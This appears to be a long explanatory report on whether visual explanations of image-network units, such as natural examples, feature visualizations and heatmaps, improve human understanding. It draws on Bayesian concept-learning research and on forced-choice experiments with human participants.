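# Do visual explanations of neural network concepts improve human understanding of the model?

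## Visual concept explanations and what it means to understand one

A visual concept explanation is a picture, or a small set of pictures, that shows a person what one part of an image-recognition network responds to. These networks learn from photographs labelled only with the final answer, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". The patterns a network learns to use in reaching that answer (fur, wheels, stripes) have no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they are and then find a way to show them to others. This work belongs to the field of interpretability, which Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Because the definition requires that a human can understand the explanation, whether an explanation succeeds is partly a question about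 people, and experiments with people can help to answer it.

### From a picture to a decision

The network receives a digital photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three for the colour of each pixel, and does arithmetic on them. Its smallest working part is the neuron, which *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) defines as the function σ(w·x + b). The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function σ. A common choice for σ turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the weights, a small batch of photographs at a time, until the network's answers mostly match the labels.

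Neurons sit in layers, each taking its input from the layer before. In a convolutional network, a small set of weights slides across the image and produces a number at every position. Researchers call the resulting grid a channel. A vision transformer, the more recent design, cuts the image into square patches and can combine information from any of them. This report uses "unit" for one neuron or one channel, and "activation" for the number a unit gives for an image.

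Later layers build on earlier ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced this through InceptionV1, an older image classifier, where units for curves feed units for circles, and units for eyes, snout, fur and tongue feed a unit for dog heads. The last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, that represents the evidence for that class. The softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities by computing e^z for each class and dividing by the total. With only two classes, a zebra logit of 5 and a horse logit of 3 give "zebra" a probability of 88%. The class with the highest probability is the network's decision.

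Suppose that one unit in a middle layer has a high activation for zebras, deckchairs and pedestrian crossings, and a low one for nearly everything else. It responds to stripes, so stripes are its concept. This unit is an imaginary example that will be used throughout, but real ones like it exist. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "airfield" and "ski resort". No label in the training set said "airplane", yet a single unit's activation was enough to tell airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. To find such units, they marked the image positions where each unit's activation was in its top 1% and measured the overlap with the area that a concept covers. For the airplane unit, the overlap was only 9% of the area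 covered by one or both, so a one-word label for a unit is useful but only approximate.

### Ways to show a concept

The simplest way to explain the stripes unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and show the ones that activate the unit most. These photographs, called natural examples, are realistic and varied, but they show stripes together with whatever usually accompanies them. If seven of the nine top photographs show zebras, a viewer cannot easily tell whether the unit responds to the stripes, the mane or the dry grass.

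A feature visualization is a synthetic image optimised to activate a unit as strongly as possible. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article that set out the method in detail, describes a procedure that starts from random noise. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces fine texture that activates the unit strongly but looks meaningless to people, so researchers blur the image or shift and rotate it slightly between steps. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, whereas a photograph also contains things that merely tend to occur alongside the cause. However, one optimised image may show only one facet of what a unit responds to, such as broad vertical stripes but not narrow diagonal ones, and it can look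 very strange.

Heatmaps colour the regions of a photograph that drive a unit or the network's final decision. Some methods calculate the effect of tiny changes to each pixel, while others hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. On a zebra photograph, the heatmap for the stripes unit would highlight the animal's flank, but the flank is also covered in fur, so the heatmap wouldn't show which of the two the unit responds to. A common complaint is that heatmaps show where the important regions are but not what in them matters. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network classified as a "shovel", a mistake that a heatmap does little to explain.

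Their own method shows groups of similar image crops beside the classified picture. It collects the images that the network assigns to one class, cuts them into crops, and records the network's activations for each crop. It then looks for a small number of recurring patterns that can be combined to approximately reconstruct those activations, and shows the crops in which each pattern is strongest. For the astronaut picture, it shows crops of dirt and crops of ski pants, which are typical of people shoveling snow. These crops make the error seem understandable to the viewer.

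These forms are easy to combine. In the experiments in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), for instance, participants saw a synthetic image, nine natural examples and a heatmap for each example.

### Units with several meanings

All of this assumes that a unit represents a single concept, but many units do not. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They found no subtle quality shared by cats and cars that would explain this. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. If the stripes unit also responded to teapots, its natural examples would be a confusing mix of stripes and teapots, and a person who failed to understand them would not be at fault.

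The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network has more patterns to represent than units, so it spreads each pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. On this view, an explanation should describe a feature, which is a direction in the network's internal activity. For example, stripes might correspond to unit 12 being fairly high, unit 90 slightly high and unit 201 low at the same time.

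Researchers usually look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the original activations from the rest. Because only a few features can be active at a time, each tends to represent one recurring pattern. For the smallest model that Colin and colleagues tested, the autoencoder turned the 384 activations for each image patch into 3,840 features, 38 of them active. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied the technique to the early layers of InceptionV1, splitting some polysemantic units into cleaner features and finding curve detectors that researchers had missed when examining units one at a time.

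*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) measures how "clean" a feature is by scoring how similar its most activating images are to one another. This takes little compute, but the images can be similar in several ways at once. A direction also may not be the right thing to look for. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that many visual concepts occupy a small region of the activity, typically with two to four dimensions. In their rabbit example, an ordinary autoencoder gives one feature for the face, while their method places the eyes and the nose at different points within a single face concept. If stripes work like this, one feature may capture only part of the concept, and pictures of that feature will not show all of it.

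Cleaner features also don't fix the weakness of natural examples. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that showing the images that activate a feature most works when the feature responds to one spot in the picture, but may fail when its response is spread out. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) instead feeds the network a blank white image, switches the feature on artificially, and has a language model describe the result.

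### Three things a person might understand

Someone who looks at nine striped photographs and thinks "stripes" has understood what one concept is. They might also want to know how the model reaches a decision, for example whether it relies on stripes to classify an image as a zebra, and how it will behave in use, for example when given a picture of a muddy zebra or a striped sofa. The photographs show what raises the unit's activation but contain no information about what the later layers do with it, so they don't support conclusions about the model's decisions or behavior, though people often draw them.

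Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether stripes matter to a model's classification of zebras. They collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, then found the direction in a layer's activity that separates the two. Their score is the share of zebra photographs for which a small step in that direction would raise the zebra logit. They found that stripes did matter, and *FastCAV* (2025) found the same with a faster version of the method. But the score ignores how much the logit rises, so a high score is compatible with a small influence.

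Switching units off gives more direct evidence. Bau and colleagues forced units in the last convolutional layer of their scene network to zero and checked how well it could still distinguish ski resorts from other scenes. Removing just four of the 512 units, those for snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units cut it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points. A person could therefore understand the concept of any of those 492 units perfectly and still know almost nothing about how the network recognises a ski resort.

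Some units with a clear meaning matter a great deal for particular decisions. This was once disputed, because some earlier results suggested that studying such units might mislead. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argued that their importance has to be judged by looking at particular classes: removing a unit selective for beds badly damaged the recognition of bed-related scenes. Pictures alone do not reveal which units matter, and *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about sparse autoencoder features.

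Understanding why a model made one decision also doesn't ensure that a person can predict its behaviour on other images. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish local understanding, which is knowing the reasons for one decision, from global understanding, which is knowing the patterns that hold in general. Someone who knows that stripes helped produce the label "zebra" for one photograph may still not know whether stripes would outweigh the cushions and legs of a striped sofa. Conversely, someone who has watched the model label a few hundred pictures may predict its labels rather well without any idea of what its units respond to.

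### Faithful explanations and understandable ones

An explanation can also be clear but wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a fluent, persuasive explanation may still miss the computations that produced an answer. Both papers are about language models, but visual explanations can be unfaithful too. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found that networks process feature visualizations very differently from natural photographs, so a crisp synthetic image of stripes may misrepresent how the unit responds to real stripes.

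People cannot tell whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Better performance on a task doesn't show that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn from the highlights when to trust the model, even though the highlights have nothing to do with its reasoning.

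That trick depends on the user seeing the explanation for each case they judge. It is much harder if people study explanations first and then predict the model's output on new images without them, which is one reason to take such experiments more seriously than ratings. These experiments still cannot prove that an explanation is faithful. An explanation should at least be reasonably faithful, understandable to its user and useful for the user's purpose, a sensible minimum that *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) takes from Liao and Vaughan. Experiments with people mainly test the last two.

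### What the tests ask

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three kinds. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that large numbers of lay participants, people without training in machine learning, can take part. Functionally-grounded evaluation computes a proxy measure instead of testing people, like the similarity score for features above, and the quality of that measure depends on the earlier human experiments that justify it.

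Most experiments on visual concepts are human-grounded. For the stripes unit, they would look like this:

| Test | What the participant does | What a good score is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | Chooses which of two new images activates the unit more | Knowing the concept |
| Name | Describes in words what the unit responds to | Knowing the concept |
| Point | Clicks where in a new image the unit responds | Knowing the concept |
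| Predict | States which class the model will give an image | Knowing how the model decides or behaves |
| Find a bias | Works out that the model relies on, say, dry grass to recognise zebras | Knowing how the model decides, and where it may fail |
| Apply later | Does one of these tasks after the explanation has gone | Having learned something that lasts |

The first is a forced-choice task. Doshi-Velez and Kim use a similar name for a different task, in which people choose which of two explanations they prefer. That task measures taste more than understanding. The prediction test is forward simulation. They also propose a harder variant in which the participant says what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different answer, such as which part of the sofa would have to be covered.

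A score means little without its chance level, the score that guessing would earn. Chance is 50% with two images to choose from, and would be 0.27% with 365 equally likely scenes. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), participants had to find the odd one out among six images, so chance was about 17%. For pointing and naming tasks, researchers have to construct a chance level. Colin and colleagues used a click on a spot of average activation for pointing, and the match between a description and pictures of a different feature for naming.

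People can answer correctly without understanding the concept, by guessing, using common sense, or picking up clues from the layout of the test. A baseline condition controls for this by giving comparable participants the same test with no explanation, or with a useless one. Researchers then credit the explanation only with the difference in scores. When Colin and colleagues replaced the informative photographs in a forced-choice task with nearly uninformative ones, participants still scored above 50%, because the test also showed them images that did not activate the unit and they could answer by elimination.

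Finally, how well participants think they understand a concept is separate from how well they score. Someone shown nine zebras in a row will confidently answer "stripes" whether the unit responds to stripes, manes or savannah. Experimenters can ask for a confidence rating with each answer and compare it with the score, and the two do not always match. Of the six models that Colin and colleagues compared, the one whose features people described most confidently was among the least well understood.

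## How people learn a visual concept from a few examples

Nine photographs of zebras fit many concepts besides stripes, and a tenth zebra would rule out none of them. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, describe the same problem for a child who hears an adult call a Dalmatian "dog". The word could mean dogs, Dalmatians, animals, spotted things or the front half of a dog. Logic alone can't determine which meaning is right, yet two- and three-year-olds learn such words from a handful of examples, often without anyone telling them what the word does not apply to. Someone looking at a unit's natural examples has a similar problem, so research on how people solve it helps predict what they will infer from an explanation and where they will go wrong.

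### Similarity and rules

In the prototype account, a learner averages the examples into a typical member and accepts new items that are close to it. Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, modeled this by representing each image by a network's activations and making the chance of accepting a new image proportional to e^(−d), where d is its distance from the average of the examples. In the exemplar account, the learner compares a new item with each example separately and adds up the similarities. This works better for a varied category, since the average of a kitten and a tiger may resemble neither. In a rule account, the learner looks for a condition that every example meets, such as "has stripes".

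The simple forms of all these accounts have trouble explaining an experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum. They told 22 students at MIT and Stanford that a puppet spoke another language, showed them one or three pictures of, say, a "fep", and asked them to find the other feps among 24 pictures. The students picked 76% of the other dogs after seeing one Dalmatian, but only 16% after seeing three. (These figures are averaged with matching trials that used green peppers and yellow trucks.) Seeing three different kinds of dog raised the share to 91%. The students chose something from the wrong group altogether, such as a vegetable when the example was a dog, less than 0.1% of the time, so careless clicking can't explain the pattern.

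If "fep" meant "dog", three Dalmatians would be a stranger set of examples than one, because someone picking dogs at random would be unlikely to pick three Dalmatians. Xu and Tenenbaum call this a suspicious coincidence, and they argue that people notice such coincidences and use them. Neither rules nor average similarity would account for the difference between one example and three, because three Dalmatians fit the rule "is a dog" as well as one does, and a Labrador is about as similar, on average, to three Dalmatians as to one.

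### Weighing the possible concepts

Their model, which extends earlier work by Tenenbaum, gives a score to every concept h that the learner considers possible, given the examples X:

P(h|X) ∝ P(h) · (1/|h|)^n

P(h) is the prior, or how plausible the concept was before the learner saw any examples. |h| is the number of things the concept covers, and n is the number of examples. The second factor assumes that the examples are random draws from the concept. If a concept covers 100 images, each has a 1 in 100 chance of coming up, so three particular draws have a chance of (1/100)^3. This factor is larger for smaller concepts, and the resulting preference for them is known as the size principle. If any example lies outside the concept, the score is zero. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives a probability.

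Suppose a learner is considering only the concepts "striped cats", "cats" and "striped things". The sizes and priors below are invented.

| Concept | Images it covers | Prior | After one striped cat | After three striped cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped cats | 20 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Cats | 100 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Striped things | 300 | 0.15 | 0.05 | under 0.001 |

For one example, the scores are 0.05/20 = 0.0025, 0.80/100 = 0.008 and 0.15/300 = 0.0005. They add up to 0.011, so "striped cats" has a probability of about 23%. For three examples, the learner divides each prior by the concept's size three times, which makes "striped cats" about eight times as probable as "cats". "Striped cats" is now the most probable of the three concepts, even though it had the lowest prior and every picture fitted all three.

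To judge whether something new belongs to the concept, the learner adds up the probabilities of the candidate concepts that include it. For a plain grey cat, the total is 0.73 after one example and 0.11 after three. Judgments are graded and look like similarity judgments while several concepts remain plausible, but they look like applying a rule once one concept has nearly all the probability.

A learner can generalize only if its prior favours some sets of images over others. If every conceivable set had the same prior, the best-scoring set would always be the one containing only the examples. Xu and Tenenbaum built their list of possible concepts from the students' ratings of how similar the objects were. To match the broad guesses that people make from one example, they also needed a prior that favours everyday categories like "dog" over "Dalmatian" or "animal".

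People don't need to do this arithmetic consciously. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, make no distinction in principle between deliberate inferences and automatic, perceptual ones. A model can also produce a similar narrowing without listing concepts. Peterson and colleagues multiplied the distance d in their prototype formula by the number of examples n, giving e^(−nd), so each extra example makes the learner stricter. The narrowing therefore doesn't prove that people weigh up hypotheses. The choice of theory still matters, because Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, point out that the leading exemplar and Bayesian models make qualitatively different predictions.

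The narrowing has held up well in adults. Spencer and colleagues challenged it in 2011 after finding that it disappeared, and even reversed, when the examples appeared one at a time. They suggested that it arises because seeing pictures side by side helps people remember the details the pictures share. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) ran 12 experiments with 50 online participants each, varying the details that differed between the earlier studies. The effect was large with the original procedure (1.27 and 1.20 standard deviations in two replications) and just as large when the pictures appeared one at a time. It disappeared only when participants did the three-example trials before the one-example trials. Their explanation is that people who had already seen three Dalmatians still had them in mind when they later saw one. The evidence on young children is more contested, and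 *Being Suspicious of Suspicious Coincidences* (2019) questions whether three- to five-year-olds learn narrow meanings in this way.

It's less clear how people treat near-duplicates, which are common among a unit's natural examples. In theory, three views of the same cat are weaker evidence than three different cats. Xu and Tenenbaum found that four-year-olds narrowed the concept after seeing three similar toys but not after hearing one toy named three times. But Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) found that adults recruited online narrowed it even when the three examples were identical.

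### What people learn from one example, or six

People can learn a new visual category from a single example. In *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task*, Tiedemann, Morgenstern and colleagues (2022) showed 17 people eight unfamiliar shapes, one at a time, and asked them to draw 12 new objects of the same kind as each, which produced 1,632 drawings. The drawings were more than copies, since another group who saw a drawing beside a deliberate copy of the original picked the copy as the closer match 95% of the time (chance was 50%). Another 15 people sorted 320 of the drawings by the shape that had inspired them and got 86% right (chance was 12.5%). Even for the quarter of the drawings that looked least like their originals, accuracy was 79%.

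In their drawings, people tended to keep a shape's distinctive features, such as an unusual spike, and vary the rest. When the shape had straight edges, so did the drawings. Swapping the distinctive parts of two objects was enough to make people see each object as belonging to the other's category.

These results show that people draw similar conclusions from one example, but not that the conclusions are correct, because the shapes belonged to no real category. A guess about what a neural network unit responds to can be right or wrong, and people may all pick out the same distinctive feature of a photograph while the unit responds to something else.

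Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, tested how quickly 70 online participants learned to tell apart two computer-generated objects that they had never seen before. The experiment covered 64 such pairs. On each of 100 trials, participants saw a new view of one of the objects for about a fifth of a second, pressed one of two keys, and learned whether their choice was correct. The first answer could only be a guess, with a 50% chance of being right. Accuracy rose to 65% after one example, 75% after about four, and 87% by the hundredth trial.

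Accuracy varied widely between pairs around those averages. For the hardest tenth of the pairs, accuracy over the whole session was only about 65%, and participants were still far from mastering many pairs at the end. Some visual distinctions are hard for people, so failing to learn a concept from nine pictures doesn't necessarily mean that the pictures were badly chosen. The learnability test of Laina and colleagues applies a similar idea to groups of images that a network has formed. Lee and DiCarlo's participants also had an advantage over most people who look at natural examples. They got feedback on every answer and saw both objects, so each view of one object was in effect a counterexample for the other.

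The drawing study supports the view that people work out how a thing could have been made and can then imagine others like it. Lee and DiCarlo found that a much simpler process predicted human learning surprisingly well, though none of their 2,408 models explained all of it. In this process, a fixed visual system describes each image, and the learner adjusts a straight dividing line between the two objects. Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024) suggest in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* that the brain may do some of both.

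Many visual concepts depend on how parts fit together. Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2023) used such concepts to give the Bayesian account a harder test in *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*. They made "alien figures" by joining small shapes edge to edge, gave a few of them a shared name, and asked online participants whether each of 9 to 13 new figures should have the same name. The examples stayed on the screen, so memory played little part. In one experiment, 32 people saw one to three examples of each concept. In another, with more complex concepts, 25 people saw three examples and 20 saw six.

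A Bayesian model based on possible recipes for building the figures matched people's answers closely, with an average correlation of 0.90. The average correlation was 0.81 for an exemplar model that used a written code for the parts, and 0.58 for one that compared the figures using a neural network's activations. *Flexible Compositional Learning of Structured Visual Concepts* (Zhou and Lake, 2021), which first reported these experiments, found that an earlier version of the Bayesian model fit people's answers almost equally well with three examples (0.948) and six (0.947).

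But extra examples did not always narrow the concept. When all the examples of a figure had the same orientation, people still accepted rotated copies, even after seeing more examples. By the size principle, the repeated orientation should have looked like a suspicious coincidence. The model could match people's answers only with a very strong prior that orientation doesn't matter. This prior is reasonable for most objects, but some units respond to lines or curves at one angle, and people may be slow to notice this from examples.

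*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly strong preference for shape. It introduced the Novel Visual References dataset, which contains 90 familiar, hybrid and invented objects, along with increasingly altered versions of each. Thirty English speakers saw an object with a made-up name next to an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that both could have the name, giving 2,400 judgments of 800 pairs. Adding or removing parts lowered the ratings fastest, followed by distorting the shape. By the tenth of up to 20 steps of alteration, average ratings for objects with missing parts or distorted shapes had dropped below 3, while changes of texture mattered much less. The study also tested five vision-language models that are now out of date, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same changes had the most effect on the models,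 but the models were much more likely than people to keep using the name.

A preference for shape makes it harder to recognise that a unit responds to stripes, because stripes are a texture and a viewer who expects a concept to be a kind of object will be drawn to "zebra". Tür and colleagues mention earlier findings that networks trained on a standard set of labelled photographs relied more on texture, while people relied on shape. They also mention later work showing that a network's reliance on texture varies with its design and training. However, the people in their own study were judging names for objects, and might well behave differently if told to look for any visual pattern.

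### Examples chosen for a reason

The factor (1/|h|)^n applies only if the examples are drawn at random from the concept, which psychologists call strong sampling. Under weak sampling, someone picks items without regard to the concept and then learns whether they belong to it. Because the concept did not affect which items were picked, the factor becomes 1 for every concept that fits the examples, and "cats" keeps its probability of 0.80 however many striped cats turn up.

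Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people appreciate the difference in a separate study with 14 adults and 24 children. Everyone saw three similar examples of a new word. In one condition a teacher who knew the word picked all three, and in the other the learner picked two of them and the experimenter confirmed they were right. People generalized more broadly when they had picked examples themselves, as the theory predicts. The effect in adults was very large but very uncertain, at 1.49 standard deviations with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 2.97. Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the study five times. Their first attempt, with 195 adults in the analysis, found an effect of only 0.17, which could have been due to chance. Together, their experiments confirmed that the effect exists but is smaller than first reported. Fernbach (2006), in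 *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, likewise found that people follow the size principle more often when they know the sampling is strong, but not consistently.

Researchers pick a unit's natural examples for their high activations, so the examples come from neither kind of sampling. Suppose the unit responds to all 300 striped things, but its 20 strongest images happen to show striped cats. Any three pictures from that top 20 will be striped cats whether the concept is "striped cats" or "striped things". The pictures therefore don't favor either concept, and the viewer should rely on the priors, which make "striped things" three times as probable. A viewer who treats the same pictures as random draws will instead consider "striped cats" more than a thousand times as probable. With nine pictures, that viewer's ratio rises to about 13 billion to one.

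The theory therefore predicts that people tend to infer too narrow a concept from strongly activating examples, and that showing more of them can make this error worse. This is an inference from the theory, not an experimental finding. The theory also treats a concept as a set with a definite boundary, whereas a unit's activation varies by degree. Someone who says "striped cats" may describe the unit's strongest responses accurately but be wrong about its weaker ones.

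People may also assume that whoever chose the pictures was trying to be helpful. *Showing versus Doing* gives a standard model of such a teacher, who chooses examples d for a concept h according to how likely they are to make a learner infer it:

P_teacher(d|h) ∝ P_learner(h|d)^α

The larger α is, the more consistently the teacher chooses the best examples. If the concept is "even numbers", {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely as random draws from a finite list. But a teacher would choose the second set, because a learner who saw the first would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2". Good teaching examples rule out rival concepts. For the stripes unit, they might be a zebra, a deckchair and a pedestrian crossing.

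A viewer who expects this kind of teaching will also draw conclusions from what is missing. A helpful teacher would have included the deckchair if the unit responded to all striped things, so its absence suggests that the unit doesn't respond to deckchairs. Lewis and Frank describe an experiment in which children reasoned this way about a toy. The children discovered fewer of the toy's other functions when a knowledgeable adult demonstrated one of them than when the demonstration looked accidental. Adults in Zhou and colleagues' study also seemed to treat sets of examples as deliberately arranged. After seeing a figure in three of its four possible orientations, they strongly preferred the fourth when they had to build a new one. They would have had no reason for that preference if they had thought the examples were independent random draws.

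Ranking photographs by activation ignores what a viewer will conclude from them, but other ways of choosing examples try to predict this. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) explains an image classifier's decisions with four photographs from a pool of about 100,000. Its method simulates a viewer and looks for the four that would lead this viewer to the classifier's answer. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a related method that picks three images to convey how a classifier represents a whole class. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (2018) chooses teaching images in a similar way and adds heatmaps to them. All of these methods depend on an accurate model of the viewer. A simpler remedy would be to show images from across the range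 of activations, or at least to tell people how the images were selected, though Fernbach's results suggest that some viewers would ignore this information.

### What a counterexample adds

A counterexample is an item that does not belong to the concept. The Bayesian model gives a score of zero to every concept that includes the counterexample. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that one Dalmatian that is a "fep" and one Labrador that isn't would be enough for a learner to infer that the word has the narrow meaning "Dalmatian", without a series of examples that all happen to be Dalmatians.

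If the learner who has seen one striped cat then sees a plain cat that does not activate the unit, "cats" is ruled out. If the striped cat was drawn at random, the probability of "striped cats" rises from 0.23 to 0.83, and "striped things" gets the remaining 0.17. A picture of a bus would have changed nothing, because none of the three concepts included buses. The most useful counterexamples are near misses, which resemble the examples in every respect but one.

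A counterexample rules out the same concepts however the examples were chosen, so it is especially valuable when the examples are extreme. But it doesn't remove the problem entirely. If the learner ignores the size principle, as is right under weak sampling, the plain cat still eliminates "cats", but the priors then favour "striped things" over "striped cats" by 0.75 to 0.25. To decide between them, the learner needs to see whether a striped sofa activates the unit. If it does, only "striped things" remains, and if it doesn't, only "striped cats" does.

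With real units, researchers first have to decide how low an activation must be for a picture to count as a counterexample. The images that activate a unit least are easy to find, but many will be like the bus, so different from the examples that no viewer would have expected the unit to respond. Near misses take more effort, because researchers have to guess what viewers might wrongly believe and then find or make pictures that would correct those beliefs.

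Counterexamples could also help people understand polysemantic units, which respond to unrelated things. In Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment, students who saw a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig with the same name applied it to 87% of the animals that weren't dogs. People who see cat faces and car fronts as examples for one unit may likewise infer a broad concept that covers both. Pictures of dogs and buses that don't activate the unit would be evidence against the broad concept and make "cats or cars" easier to accept.

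## Experiments that ask people which image a unit responds to

Someone who has learned from a set of pictures that a unit responds to stripes should be able to tell which of two new images activates it more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) built a forced-choice task around this idea in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They mainly wanted to know how much feature visualizations help people, and included natural examples as a simple baseline.

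On each trial, the participant saw reference images for one unit on both sides of a screen. In the fullest version, nine images on one side activated the unit most and nine on the other side activated it least. The reference images were either all photographs or all synthetic. Two new photographs, the query images, appeared between the two sets, one with very high activation and one with very low activation. The participant chose the query image they thought also activated the unit strongly by clicking a number beneath it, from 1 for "not confident" to 3 for "very confident". A green box then appeared around the correct photograph. There was no time limit, but the computer recorded how long each answer took.

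For the stripes unit, one side might show zebras and deckchairs, the other might show fog and bowls of soup, and the query images might be a striped shirt and a lake. Lay participants didn't need to know what a unit was, because the experimenter told them that the strongly activating images were a computer program's "favorite images" and asked which query image would be another favorite.

The units were channels of InceptionV1, and each channel's activation was averaged over all positions in the image. The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. On a few extra trials, one query image was a copy of a reference image, so anyone paying attention would answer correctly.

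### Photographs against synthetic images

The first experiment tested ten people familiar with convolutional networks on 45 units. They chose the correct image 92% of the time when the references were photographs (the baseline) and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images (feature visualizations). Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they chose correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

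The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and covered 80 units. Borowski and colleagues now varied the number of reference images and whether these included the least activating images.

| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine most and nine least activating | 92% | 82% |
| Second | Nine most and nine least activating | 91% | 72% |
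| Second | One most activating | 73% | about 65% |

Participants did better with photographs than with synthetic images in every layout. They also did better with nine images than with one, and better when they also saw the least activating images. Both changes helped more with photographs. Between the two experiments, which used different units and different people, the score for photographs barely changed, while the score for synthetic images fell by ten points in the same layout. The 82% for synthetic images is therefore probably less dependable than the 92% for photographs.

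Experts and lay participants did not differ significantly. The groups had only 10 and 13 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, but participants clearly did not need to know how networks work to do the task. Hand-picking units with clear-looking visualizations also made little difference. This is some evidence against the suspicion that published feature visualizations look convincing only because researchers pick the best ones.

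Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the query images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right thing to test, since people mostly want explanations of how units respond to natural images. They add that researchers have often described it as a strength that synthetic images need not look like photographs, because this might show more precisely what a unit responds to. It gave people no such benefit, at least in this task.

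Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were. Their average rating was roughly neutral on a scale from −100 to +100. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the correct photograph and couldn't explain how they had done it.

### Predicting the effect of a change

A person can do well at this task without knowing what activates the unit. If zebras usually stand in dry grass, someone who thinks that a unit for stripes responds to grass will still choose an image of a zebra over one of a lake. Synthetic images ought to prevent this mistake, because they contain only what raised the activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they do.

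The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants looked at nine reference images and then chose the copy they thought activated the unit more.

Suppose the unit responds to stripes and the photograph shows a zebra in dry grass. One copy has a square covering the stripes, and the other has a square covering the grass. Someone who believes that the unit responds to grass will choose the wrong copy. The task tests causal understanding because knowing what causes an effect includes knowing what would happen if you changed the cause. Recognising the kind of scene the unit tends to respond to isn't enough, because both copies show the same scene.

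The main experiment covered 18 units of InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues recruited lay participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the answers of 50 people in each of five conditions. Guessing would again be correct 50% of the time.

| Reference images, or rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
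| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| Simple rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Simple rule: cover the plainer region | 63% |

All four kinds of reference image were significantly better than no reference images, but no kind was significantly better than another. Each figure had a margin of three to five points, so the experiment could have failed to detect a small advantage for synthetic images, but not a large one.

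People could reach 60% without reference images because the photographs contain clues. Many have an obvious main subject, and covering it is more likely to lower the activation than covering a patch of sky. The two rules in the table use only such clues and ignore the unit, yet they scored within about four points of people who had studied nine reference images. The participants may not have followed these rules, but they could have scored about as well while knowing little about the unit.

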